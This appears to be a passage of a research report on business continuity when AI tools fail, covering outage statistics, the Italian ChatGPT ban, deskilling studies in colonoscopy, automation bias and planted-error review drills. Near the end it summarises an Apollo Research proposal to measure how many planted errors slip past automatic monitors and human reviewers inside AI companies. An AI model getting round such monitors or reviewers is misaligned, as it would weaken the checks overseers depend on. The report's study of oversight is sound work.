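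IBTimes Australia's *When the Cloud Goes Down* (2026) reports that the outage also sent some British hospital staff back to paper patient records, led hospitals to cancel some operations, and disrupted urgent referrals, including cancer referrals. It gives no numbers and names no hospital. The disruption came from losing email and related software, so it isn't evidence of how clinicians manage without AI. It does show that falling back on paper did not keep the whole service running. Hospitals that rehearse planned downtime have produced more detailed evidence on this.

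A fallback can also fail at the recipient's end. Rohit Choudhary, who runs the software company Acceldata, told Shinde and colleagues that his staff had Slack, WhatsApp, text messages and Zoom as well as email, but still struggled to reach customers. He did not explain why, but one likely reason is that many customers had also lost their usual tools. A drill confined to one organisation would tend to miss this problem unless someone played a customer who does not answer.

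### The fallback staff chose for themselves

During the November outage, one in eleven Copilot users switched to another AI tool, according to a CultureAI analysis reported in ITPro's *Looking for workarounds*. Of those who switched, 40% used free accounts or tools that required no account, and a third of that group entered personal or sensitive business data. That is about 12 in every 1,000 Copilot users.

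CultureAI sells in this market and benefits if employers worry about unapproved AI. Harmonic Security, another vendor, found a 120% rise in Copilot users' visits to free AI tools during the outage. ITPro gives no sample size or method for either figure. It also gives no starting level for Harmonic's figure, so the share of users could have risen from 1% to 2.2% or from 10% to 22%. CultureAI's figures don't show how many of the 12 would have pasted the same data into the same tool on a day without an outage.

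The other ten in eleven are harder to interpret. Some probably waited, some worked by hand, and some may have noticed nothing, since Copilot was still partly working. *Microsoft Copilot Outage Disrupts Users, Company Investigates*, a CRN article on an earlier outage, reports one Texas IT supplier's impression that customers were waiting or using another approved tool.

Despite these weaknesses, the finding is a reason for organisers of switch-off drills to record how people did the work as well as how much they did. If organisers count only finished cases, a handler who pastes claim files into a free chatbot will look like the best performer. Emanuela Zaccone of the security company Sysdig advises employers to name an approved fallback tool before an outage, so that nobody has to choose one under pressure. Michael Marriott of Harmonic would let staff use free tools for public material but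 block them from entering confidential documents, accepting that some work must wait. A drill could test either rule by including both public and confidential documents in the morning's work.

### What an outage count measures

The most widely repeated figures on AI outages come from Ookla, which runs Downdetector, a website where people report that a service is not working. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that the company counted six days of high disruption for four AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Ookla used American reports and counted a day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports.

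The total counts each service's days separately, so it does not mean that AI failed on 51 of the quarter's 90 days. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026), Claude had 39 of these days, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two. Most of the increase therefore came from Claude, which had received almost no reports in early 2025.

That low start matters because the threshold is ten times a service's median daily reports. A service with a median of 20 crosses it at 201. ChatGPT's median was 1,166 in April 2026, according to nocode.tech's *User-reported AI disruptions surged 85% in a year* (2026), so it would need more than 11,660. If Ookla calculated each median over the whole period, the low numbers in Claude's early months would have lowered its threshold, and growth in its use could have put later days above it without any change in the share of requests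 that failed. Claude may well have become less reliable, but we can't separate that from its growing popularity using this count.

User reports count the people who noticed a problem and reported it, so they are a poor guide to how long the problem lasted. On 3 September ChatGPT drew more than 340,000 reports worldwide, its highest total in over a year, although Grok was out for longer. News of an outage may also prompt more people to report it.

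Automatic probes record when an outage starts and ends, which is closer to what a continuity planner needs. ThousandEyes' *Claude Outage Analysis June 23 2026* (2026) describes a disruption that the network-monitoring company detected by sending requests to Claude's API from many places. Errors began at about 14.20 UTC and the service had apparently recovered by 15.20. The network showed no unusual loss or delay, which suggested a fault in Anthropic's own service. An organisation can time outages itself by running a similar probe against the model it uses, but the probe would not time a silent failure.

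### When the provider withdraws the model

Providers also take models away on purpose. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 after its launch in June 2026, and OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT. OpenAI also decided, for commercial reasons, to end Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, bought the tool. Its announcement, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026), proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

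Customers had 76 days' notice. By Grance and colleagues' estimates, that is enough time to prepare an ordinary tabletop exercise but probably not a full simulation. A customer who began planning on the day of the announcement could have talked through the change and tested another model on old work.

Cursor's position also shows how one event can weaken the plan for another. Cursor had trouble on 3 September, when Grok and Claude failed together. Without OpenAI's models, it would have one fewer alternative the next time that happened. Customers who had counted Cursor as protection against any one provider failing would need to revise that entry in their register, even though Cursor was still on sale.

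Manual work is also only a temporary solution when a model is withdrawn. If the claims office lost its agent permanently and kept working manually, it would fall behind by 50 claims an hour, or 400 in an eight-hour day, and never catch up. The office can work manually while it brings in a replacement, which it has to test on its own cases before relying on it. A retirement or a contract dispute may leave weeks for this, but a suspension may leave no time, so the office has to choose a second model in advance.

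### How far case reports can be trusted

None of these accounts has a comparison group. Acceldata struggled to reach its customers with several backup channels, but perhaps it would have done worse with only one. Testing whether rehearsal helps would require comparing organisations that had practised with similar ones that had not, during the same outage. The November failure reached 74 countries and would have suited such a study. Employers could still try a small version using their own records. They could compare the cases each team closed on 12 and 13 November with those it closed on the previous Thursday and Friday, then see whether the change differed between teams that had rehearsed and teams that had not.

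The cases are also mostly failures that were easy to notice. Every outage described here produced error messages, and the provider acknowledged it on a status page. Ookla's method can find only problems that thousands of people notice on the same day. A model that gave one insurer slightly wrong answers for a month would appear in none of these records, so the absence of such failures here is not evidence that they are rare.

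Even less is known about lost work. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses from the Microsoft outage at about $7 billion. IBTimes Australia reports the figure without explaining how it was calculated. The estimate covers the whole disruption and does not separate out the loss of Copilot. For a continuity plan, it would be more useful to know how many cases staff in one office finished without the AI, how many of those were wrong, and how long the backlog lasted.

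## How people perform when AI is taken away

Suppose the claims office switches its agent off for a morning and the handlers settle 24 claims an hour, when the continuity plan assumed 30. The handlers may have lost some of their ability to assess claims by relying on the agent, which is called deskilling, and practice would help. Or they may assess claims as well as ever but lack a form, a login or a colleague that the office gave up once the agent arrived, in which case the office has to fix its fallback process.

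Some researchers have followed people's work in the days after they lost an AI tool. Others have measured unaided performance, meaning how well people do a task without AI, before and after a period of using it. Most of the evidence on sudden loss comes from software development and office work, and most of the evidence on lasting skill comes from medicine.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

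At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until 28 April. Developers in other European countries kept their access, which gave researchers a large comparison group of similar people. Researchers had no such group for the outages of 2026.

Two teams used records from GitHub, a site where developers store code and work on it together. The site time-stamps every action in a public project. Both teams subtracted the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes influences that all the countries shared, such as the approach of Easter.

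*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared Monday 27 to Thursday 30 March with the same four days a week later. It recorded whether each user did any productive work on GitHub each day, such as submitting code. Output in Italy as a whole did not change measurably. The clearest loss was in closing issues, the bugs and requests on a project's to-do list. The share of users who closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4%.

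Less experienced users, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became more active without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing productive work on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 23.4%, though the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 4 points. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. The effect peaked two days after the ban and then shrank.

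Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these users faulty code that they were slow to notice and fix. They cite an analysis of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They acknowledge that ChatGPT might instead have distracted the users.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban in *Beyond Code* and reached almost the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 users for sixteen weeks and counted the projects each person started, the changes they saved and the changes they proposed to other people's projects. During the ban, this total was 6.4% lower in Italy than it would otherwise have been (95% interval roughly 2% to 10%). The average Italian user recorded about six such actions a week, so the loss was about one action every two and a half weeks.

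| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Measure of output | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of productive actions that week |
| All users | No clear change | Down 6.4% |
| Least experienced | Up 1.9 points (newer half of accounts) | Down 15.2% (newest quarter of accounts) |
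| Most experienced | No clear change in output, fewer issues closed | No clear change |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Kreitmeir and Raschky studying only four days, which is shorter than a software cycle of design, coding and testing. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Bonabi and colleagues' own weekly estimates show output already down 7.9% in the first week of the ban, which includes those four days.

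Part of the difference may come from how Kreitmeir and Raschky measured output, which was by whether a developer was active each day. A developer who used to save ten changes on Tuesday, and now saves three on Tuesday and three on Wednesday, is active on more days but saves fewer changes. However, they also tried counts and report broadly similar results. The two studies also group developers differently. An account opened in 2017 was up to six years old at the time of the ban, so some of Kreitmeir and Raschky's "less experienced" users would be intermediate in *Beyond Code*. Account age is also a crude guide to experience, because a programmer with twenty years' experience may have joined GitHub only recently.

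Bonabi and colleagues' estimate of the average effect probably deserves more weight, because their study covered a longer period and matched Italian users with foreign users who had similar records. The effect on novices is still unclear. Output was close to normal in the second and third weeks of the ban, then 7.4% down in the fourth. If people had been steadily adapting to the loss, output would have recovered more smoothly.

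The two teams also disagree about whether developers had a fallback. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024, which would have left Italians with no other major general-purpose chatbot during the ban. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as the developer types, stayed available. Output fell about as much in projects written in languages Copilot supported as in other projects, so few people seem to have switched to it. Some Italians got round the ban with software that hides a user's location, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for it jumped.

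Neither team knew which developers used ChatGPT, and the share who relied on it is unknown, so the average is hard to apply to a particular office. If, for example, a third of the Italian developers relied on it and the rest were unaffected by the ban, an overall fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 19% in that third.

### From a chatbot to an agent

ChatGPT had been public for four months when Italy blocked it. Developers typed a question into a web page, copied the answer and fitted it into their own code, and most could presumably remember how they had worked before ChatGPT. A coding agent in 2026 may open the files, write the change, run the tests and propose the result. When it stops, its users have to do more steps themselves, and they may have gone much longer without doing them. The tools have also become more accurate, so Kreitmeir and Raschky's explanation for the gain among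 newer users is weaker today.

The 6.4% figure is therefore probably too low for an organisation that has handed whole tasks to agents. Volunteers on public projects can also leave a problem until next month, which a claims handler cannot do.

No comparable analysis of the 2025 and 2026 outages appears to exist. When a failure at Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT in November 2025, the press reported how much workers had come to depend on it, but such reports do not measure lost output. Worldwide outages are also harder to study than a national ban because they leave no unaffected country to compare with. Researchers would have to compare heavy users with people who rarely use AI, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. A three-hour outage is also often too short to show up in weekly figures.

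### Four working days without language models

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four consecutive working days and to open an online diary whenever they felt the urge to use a model. Ten people completed the study: six university students, a junior developer, a private English teacher, a content creator and a DJ. They wrote 200 diary entries in total and then gave interviews of about an hour each.

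The participants put work off and lowered their standards. One postponed tasks until the study ended, and another gave up organising information she would normally give a model. A graduate student who always had ChatGPT revise her English emails to her professor decided they did not have to be perfect. Several participants underestimated how long a task would take without help. An English teacher grew nervous when she saw how long it took to find materials, and she rearranged her schedule or worked overtime.

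Participants disliked asking other people for help because they expected to be a burden, though two of those who did ask found people more useful than the models. Participants also found web searches laborious because they had to choose keywords and piece the results together themselves. But they understood their work better when they had built the argument themselves, and felt more strongly that it was their own.

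Oh and colleagues argue that these gaps result from reorganising work around the models and should not count as skill degradation. Part of their evidence fits this well. Someone who sends a less polished email may write English as well as she did three years ago, but she has stopped allowing time for revision. The teacher's schedule depended on preparing at a speed that only the AI made possible.

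All ten participants, however, said that using language models had hindered the development of their skills. The developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug", and blamed his habit of copying code back and forth without understanding it. An undergraduate had never done a certain kind of coding task without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. She never acquired the skill, so practice sessions designed to refresh an old one would not help her much.

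The diaries can't show which account is right, because Oh and colleagues did not test anyone's ability. They also chose people who scored as dependent on language models, and the participants knew the end date. The same undergraduate said she would not have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week. Drills may have the same problem if teams can choose the date, since teams will tend to pick a week without difficult work.

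The diaries give another reason not to judge a drill by the number of cases finished. A team might complete its usual number of reports by postponing the difficult ones and skipping the final check, so organisers should record postponed cases too. They could also ask staff before the drill to estimate how long each task will take by hand, because continuity plans often depend on such estimates.

### Experienced doctors on days without AI

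The best-known evidence that using AI can weaken people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

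*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The equipment switched the AI on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. This was similar to holding a switch-off drill every few days. Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. They compared unaided examinations from the following three months with unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced.

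The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. Before they began using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on the days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. That is a drop of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the drop is real, doctors working unaided would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients out of every 1,000.

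The loss seems to have been in less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed almost the same, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. With so few serious cases, though, the study could have missed a real change in either direction.

The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior", partly because it appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. They also noted that rates fell further in centres where they had started higher. This would be expected if the better doctors had more skill to lose, but chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually good autumn would probably have had a more ordinary winter with or without AI.

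Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, calls the result an early signal and lists time trends, season and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would tend to raise it because men have more adenomas. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced.

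*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) points out a more troublesome gap in the Polish study, which did not report how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera. This time could strongly affect how much they find. If the clinics had become busier that winter, doctors might have hurried and found less without losing any skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. The study had no comparison group of similar centres without AI over the same six months.

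A plausible mechanism is that people who get used to waiting for the AI's markers may search less actively when the AI is unavailable. Zhou describes an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when the AI was marking suspicious spots. It matters whether searching less is a lost skill or a bad habit, because a doctor could correct a habit in a few days.

### When the AI was removed for good

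*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, planned in advance, of 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. When they joined, seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other six had done more. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or larger.

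| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Unaided afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced (adenomas of any size) | 28.4% | Not part of the main comparison | 22.4%, with AI still in use on other days |
| Norwegian, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after removal |
| Norwegian, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after removal |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, and Pedersen and colleagues report neither deskilling nor lasting improvement. By the end, the rate had fallen for six of the thirteen doctors, risen for five and hardly changed for two.

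This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp at the end were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That is compatible with a detection rate that fell to about 23%, rose to about 31%, or ended anywhere in between. A fall to 23% would be a loss of five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study.

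Ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors. Their final examinations in the study took place, on average, about seventeen months after their first, long enough for a trainee to improve a good deal. Their later patients also had a higher median age and fewer cases of inflammatory bowel disease. Three of the seven doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. Like Budzyń and colleagues, the Norwegian team had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so they could not separate the effect of AI from that of time. They make the same criticism of a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), who found that detection without AI remained stable after a clinic introduced the technology.

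The choice of measure may matter too. Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps they judged by eye to be at least 5 mm, while the Polish researchers counted adenomas of every size. If doctors who are used to AI mainly miss the smallest growths, the Norwegian figures would not show it. The experienced Norwegian doctors had also gained nothing from the AI while it was on. They may have paid it little attention and so had little chance to become dependent on it.

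Pedersen and colleagues give most weight to timing. When the Polish doctors worked unaided, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. A loss that comes with regular use might fade after people stop using AI. Nobody has tested this directly, but if it is right, the Polish result is more relevant to outages and drills, because an outage affects people who were using AI until it failed. A good score after several months without AI would be weak evidence of how they would perform on the first morning of an outage.

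### Learning a task with AI help

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about cause, but so far they mostly concern people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

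Engineers who handed the whole task to the AI learned little, while some who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions did well in the quiz. This comparison is weaker than the main one because participants chose how to use the AI, and the keener ones may have asked more questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a year later.

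Other evidence on learning is mixed. Bonabi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2024), in which learners who had practised with a language model did worse than a control group in an exam without it. They also cite a laboratory study in which students who worked with a model improved their coding skills overall but gained little in debugging. In their own Italian data, developers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, a result of borderline statistical significance. They read this as a sign that ChatGPT helps people acquire skills. However, they counted a language as taken up as soon as it appeared in someone's project. A developer can write a working program in a new language with ChatGPT and still be unable to fix it alone, as they would have to during an outage.

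For the claims office, these experiments are mainly a warning about new staff. A handler who settled claims for ten years before the agent arrived has an old skill to fall back on, but one who joined last year may have learned only how to confirm a proposal. The team's average could look acceptable in a drill even if the newest handlers can barely start, so organisers should report results separately for people who learned the job before the AI arrived and those who learned it afterwards.

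### What pilots kept and what they lost

Aviation offers a precedent involving ordinary cockpit automation, such as an autopilot and a moving map, rather than AI in the present sense. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of this automation.

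The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map, deciding on the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered from the flight while the automation was on.

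Bainbridge expected physical skill and knowledge to fade alike, but on this evidence physical control lasts better than she thought. The study tested only sixteen pilots in a simulator, and without scores from before they flew automated aircraft, nobody can say how much any of them had lost. Airline pilots also have to take regular simulator checks, while few office workers are tested in a similar way.

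If office work follows the same pattern, a short exercise could give a false sense of security. Handlers might quickly find and fill in the right form, yet struggle to notice that two documents contradict each other or that a claim falls under an unusual exclusion. A drill that uses only simple claims would miss this. The drill also needs cases in which handlers must work out the next step without cues from the paperwork.

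### What a drill must record to identify deskilling

The 24 claims an hour at the start could have several causes, and each leaves different traces.

| Possible cause | What the organisers would see |
|---|---|
| Deskilling | Handlers do worse than in their own earlier unaided sessions, with the same tools and similar claims, and they do not recover after a session or two |
| A skill never learned | The poor results come mostly from people who joined after the AI |
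| Unfamiliarity | A slow first session, then a quick improvement in the second and third |
| Understaffing | Each handler works at the expected speed and accuracy, but there are too few handlers |
| Missing tools | Handlers lose time waiting for records, logins or forms, and speed up once they have them |
| Rearranged work | Handlers assess claims well, but the files now arrive in an order or format that suits only the agent |

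To separate these causes, the office first needs a baseline, an earlier measurement of the same people doing the same kind of work unaided. The best time to take it is before the AI is introduced. An office that didn't do so can look for old records, though claims from three years ago may have been simpler. If there are no usable records, the first drill becomes the baseline. The office can then tell whether handlers are slow now and, from later drills, whether they are getting slower, but not how the first two years with the agent affected them.

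The next step is to repeat the session. If handlers settle 24 claims an hour in the first session, 28 in the second and 30 in the third, they were out of practice with the procedure, and the plan's figure is attainable. The office still can't count on that figure on the first morning of a real outage unless it repeats the sessions often enough to keep the gain. If handlers stay at 24 with good tools and full staffing, the case for deskilling is stronger. A convenient way to collect such data, modelled on the Polish centres, is to switch off the AI for part of the office's work on randomly chosen days. This would provide regular unaided results and keep teams from picking quiet days. Sánchez also proposes auditing clinicians' unassisted competence as a possible safety indicator, but says that researchers have yet to validate the idea.

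A comparison group is the hardest part to arrange, and neither colonoscopy study had one. Suppose handlers who use the agent settle 90% of a set of old claims correctly by hand in January, and 80% of a similar set in July. A second team, which will not receive the agent until August, falls from 91% to 87% over the same months, perhaps because new policy wording has made claims harder. The agent did not cause that four-point fall. If the teams are otherwise alike, the other six points of the first team's fall may reflect six months of working with the agent. An office that introduces its AI one team at a time can make this comparison with little extra work, as long as it tests every team before the first one starts using the AI.

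Small drills can detect only large losses of accuracy. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, the office would need to test about 680 claims in each round, which is 23 hours of manual work at 30 claims an hour. To detect a fall from 90% to 75%, it would need only about 97 claims, or a little over three hours' work. Both figures assume that each claim is an independent test, but a few weak handlers may make most of the errors, so the office would need more claims, spread over more people. It can therefore detect a large fall in one morning without AI, but it would have to combine the results of many sessions to detect a slow decline.

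## Whether people catch wrong recommendations

A handler who can settle a claim alone may still confirm a wrong proposal from the agent. The usual explanation is automation bias, which can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Sánchez notes that aviation researchers described it first and that others later found it among doctors using decision-support software.

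Careful people can make either mistake. Checking a proposal properly can take almost as long as doing the work, and if the agent is right 99 times in 100, nearly every check finds nothing. A handler who gradually checks less is responding sensibly to experience, but is less likely to notice when the agent starts to ignore the excess. Researchers measure how often people miss an AI's mistakes by making it wrong on purpose, so that they know the right answer to every case.

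### Radiologists and misleading marks

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

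The radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* never read the images without AI, Diagnostic Imaging reports, and some of the 12 images may have been difficult anyway. In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm.

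| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Harmless scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Harmless scans rated unremarkable, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

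Experience helped in both experiments. False marks apparently did not affect the most experienced readers of brain scans, though only three readers were in that group. Very experienced mammogram readers still misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

An AI that overlooks something can be just as misleading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later experiment in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. The median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which fits the idea from colonoscopy that people search less actively when they expect a machine to search for them. In the claims office, the equivalent error is an agent failing to refer a suspicious claim for investigation, and a drill that plants only wrong sums would not test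 whether staff catch it.

Experience may protect people from wrong recommendations because they know the work better. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared early-stage radiology residents with advanced ones who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Misleading estimates nearly halved the early-stage residents' diagnostic accuracy on cancers but made no clear difference to the advanced group. Even with correct estimates, the early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of cancers. Someone who can't classify an image alone has little basis for rejecting a wrong suggestion, so telling them to be more sceptical of AI would not help much.

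### Physicians with a faulty chatbot

Training in AI does not prevent the problem either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which physicians could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, about fictitious patients. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six cases. One group received error-free advice, while the other received advice into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors.

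About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the chatbot, and the group whose chatbot gave flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who ignored the chatbot could not be misled by it, so the harm to those who used it was probably greater than the difference between the group averages. The lower scores show that a certificate in AI literacy is poor evidence that reviewers will catch mistakes, since all the participants had taken a course in it. For the same reason, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

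*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians interpreted chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Inaccurate advice made them less accurate, whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. An office that adds a second reviewer should therefore hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, who may otherwise agree with it.

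### Code that passed its checks

The experiment closest to work with an AI agent comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks. A coding agent wrote each solution, and participants could read it, run it, change it or question the agent before handing it over. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, which the check did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

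Participants readily identified the faults that made the check fail, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In one task, the agent's code was meant to total a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, much as the claims agent ignores the excess. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

Hardly anyone skipped checking altogether. Dissanayake and colleagues followed each silent-defect task to the point where the participant went wrong.

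| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the automatic one | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The most common failure was checking something irrelevant to the fault. Many participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, and neither was likely to reveal the fault. In five tasks, the wrong result was on the screen but the participant did not notice the error.

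Beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. After 34 of 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager can't rely on reviewers' confidence to find missed errors.

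Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The difference includes time spent making the repair, so it doesn't measure only how carefully they checked.

These exercises were short and had little at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more on serious work. But professionals describe similar habits. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them very experienced and 12 at one large technology company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. In the claims office, a handler may similarly assume that a proposal is right because the payment software accepts it.

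### When a better AI makes harder mistakes

Improving the AI reduces the number of errors but can make the remaining ones harder to catch. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this with face recognition in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. Face recognition software compares two photographs and reports a match if their similarity exceeds a set threshold. The researchers collected pairs of photographs of different people that four commercial algorithms would wrongly match. They asked 801 people without training in face comparison to judge 12 pairs each, nine of different people and three of the same person.

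Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest settings in the experiment, where the software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people. They accepted 21% at the strictest settings, where it wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million. At those settings, the software had already rejected pairs who looked only moderately alike, so the remaining false matches were between people who looked almost identical.

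Stricter settings are still safer overall. Out of a million comparisons between different people, a setting that allows one false match in 1,000 gives about 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers would accept roughly 85. A setting that allows one in 100,000 gives ten, of which they would accept about two. These figures are rough because Edakoth and colleagues chose the most similar pairs within each range, but the direction is clear. Reviewers can catch a smaller share of mistakes because the AI has improved, so an office that plants last year's mistakes after an upgrade will overrate its reviewers.

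Reviewers' error rates also differed almost twofold between algorithms of comparable accuracy. A firm that changes its model should therefore repeat its planted-error drill, even if the new model scores the same as the old one in technical tests.

Edakoth and colleagues did not tell reviewers the software's decisions, so automation bias played no part in these results. Reviewers who knew that the software had reported a match might well accept more false matches. Edakoth and colleagues also did not compare reviewers by experience, though they expect trained examiners to do better.

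### Precedents at airports and in laboratories

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes using planted errors to measure human review inside AI companies. The measure would be the share of these errors that get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers.

The claims office can use the same measure if it has a program that screens proposals before handlers see them. Suppose the organisers plant 20 errors, the program stops 12, and handlers catch five of the remaining eight. Three of the 20 errors get through, a miss rate of 15%. The organisers also need the handlers' own miss rate, which is three of eight, or 38%, because it shows how exposed the office would be if the program failed.

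Pistillo and colleagues cite two precedents from American regulation, neither of which depends on AI. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images that airport screeners watch, and records how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known results alongside those of real patients, and face sanctions if they don't. The laboratory isn't told these results in advance, but its staff may still be able to tell which samples are tests.

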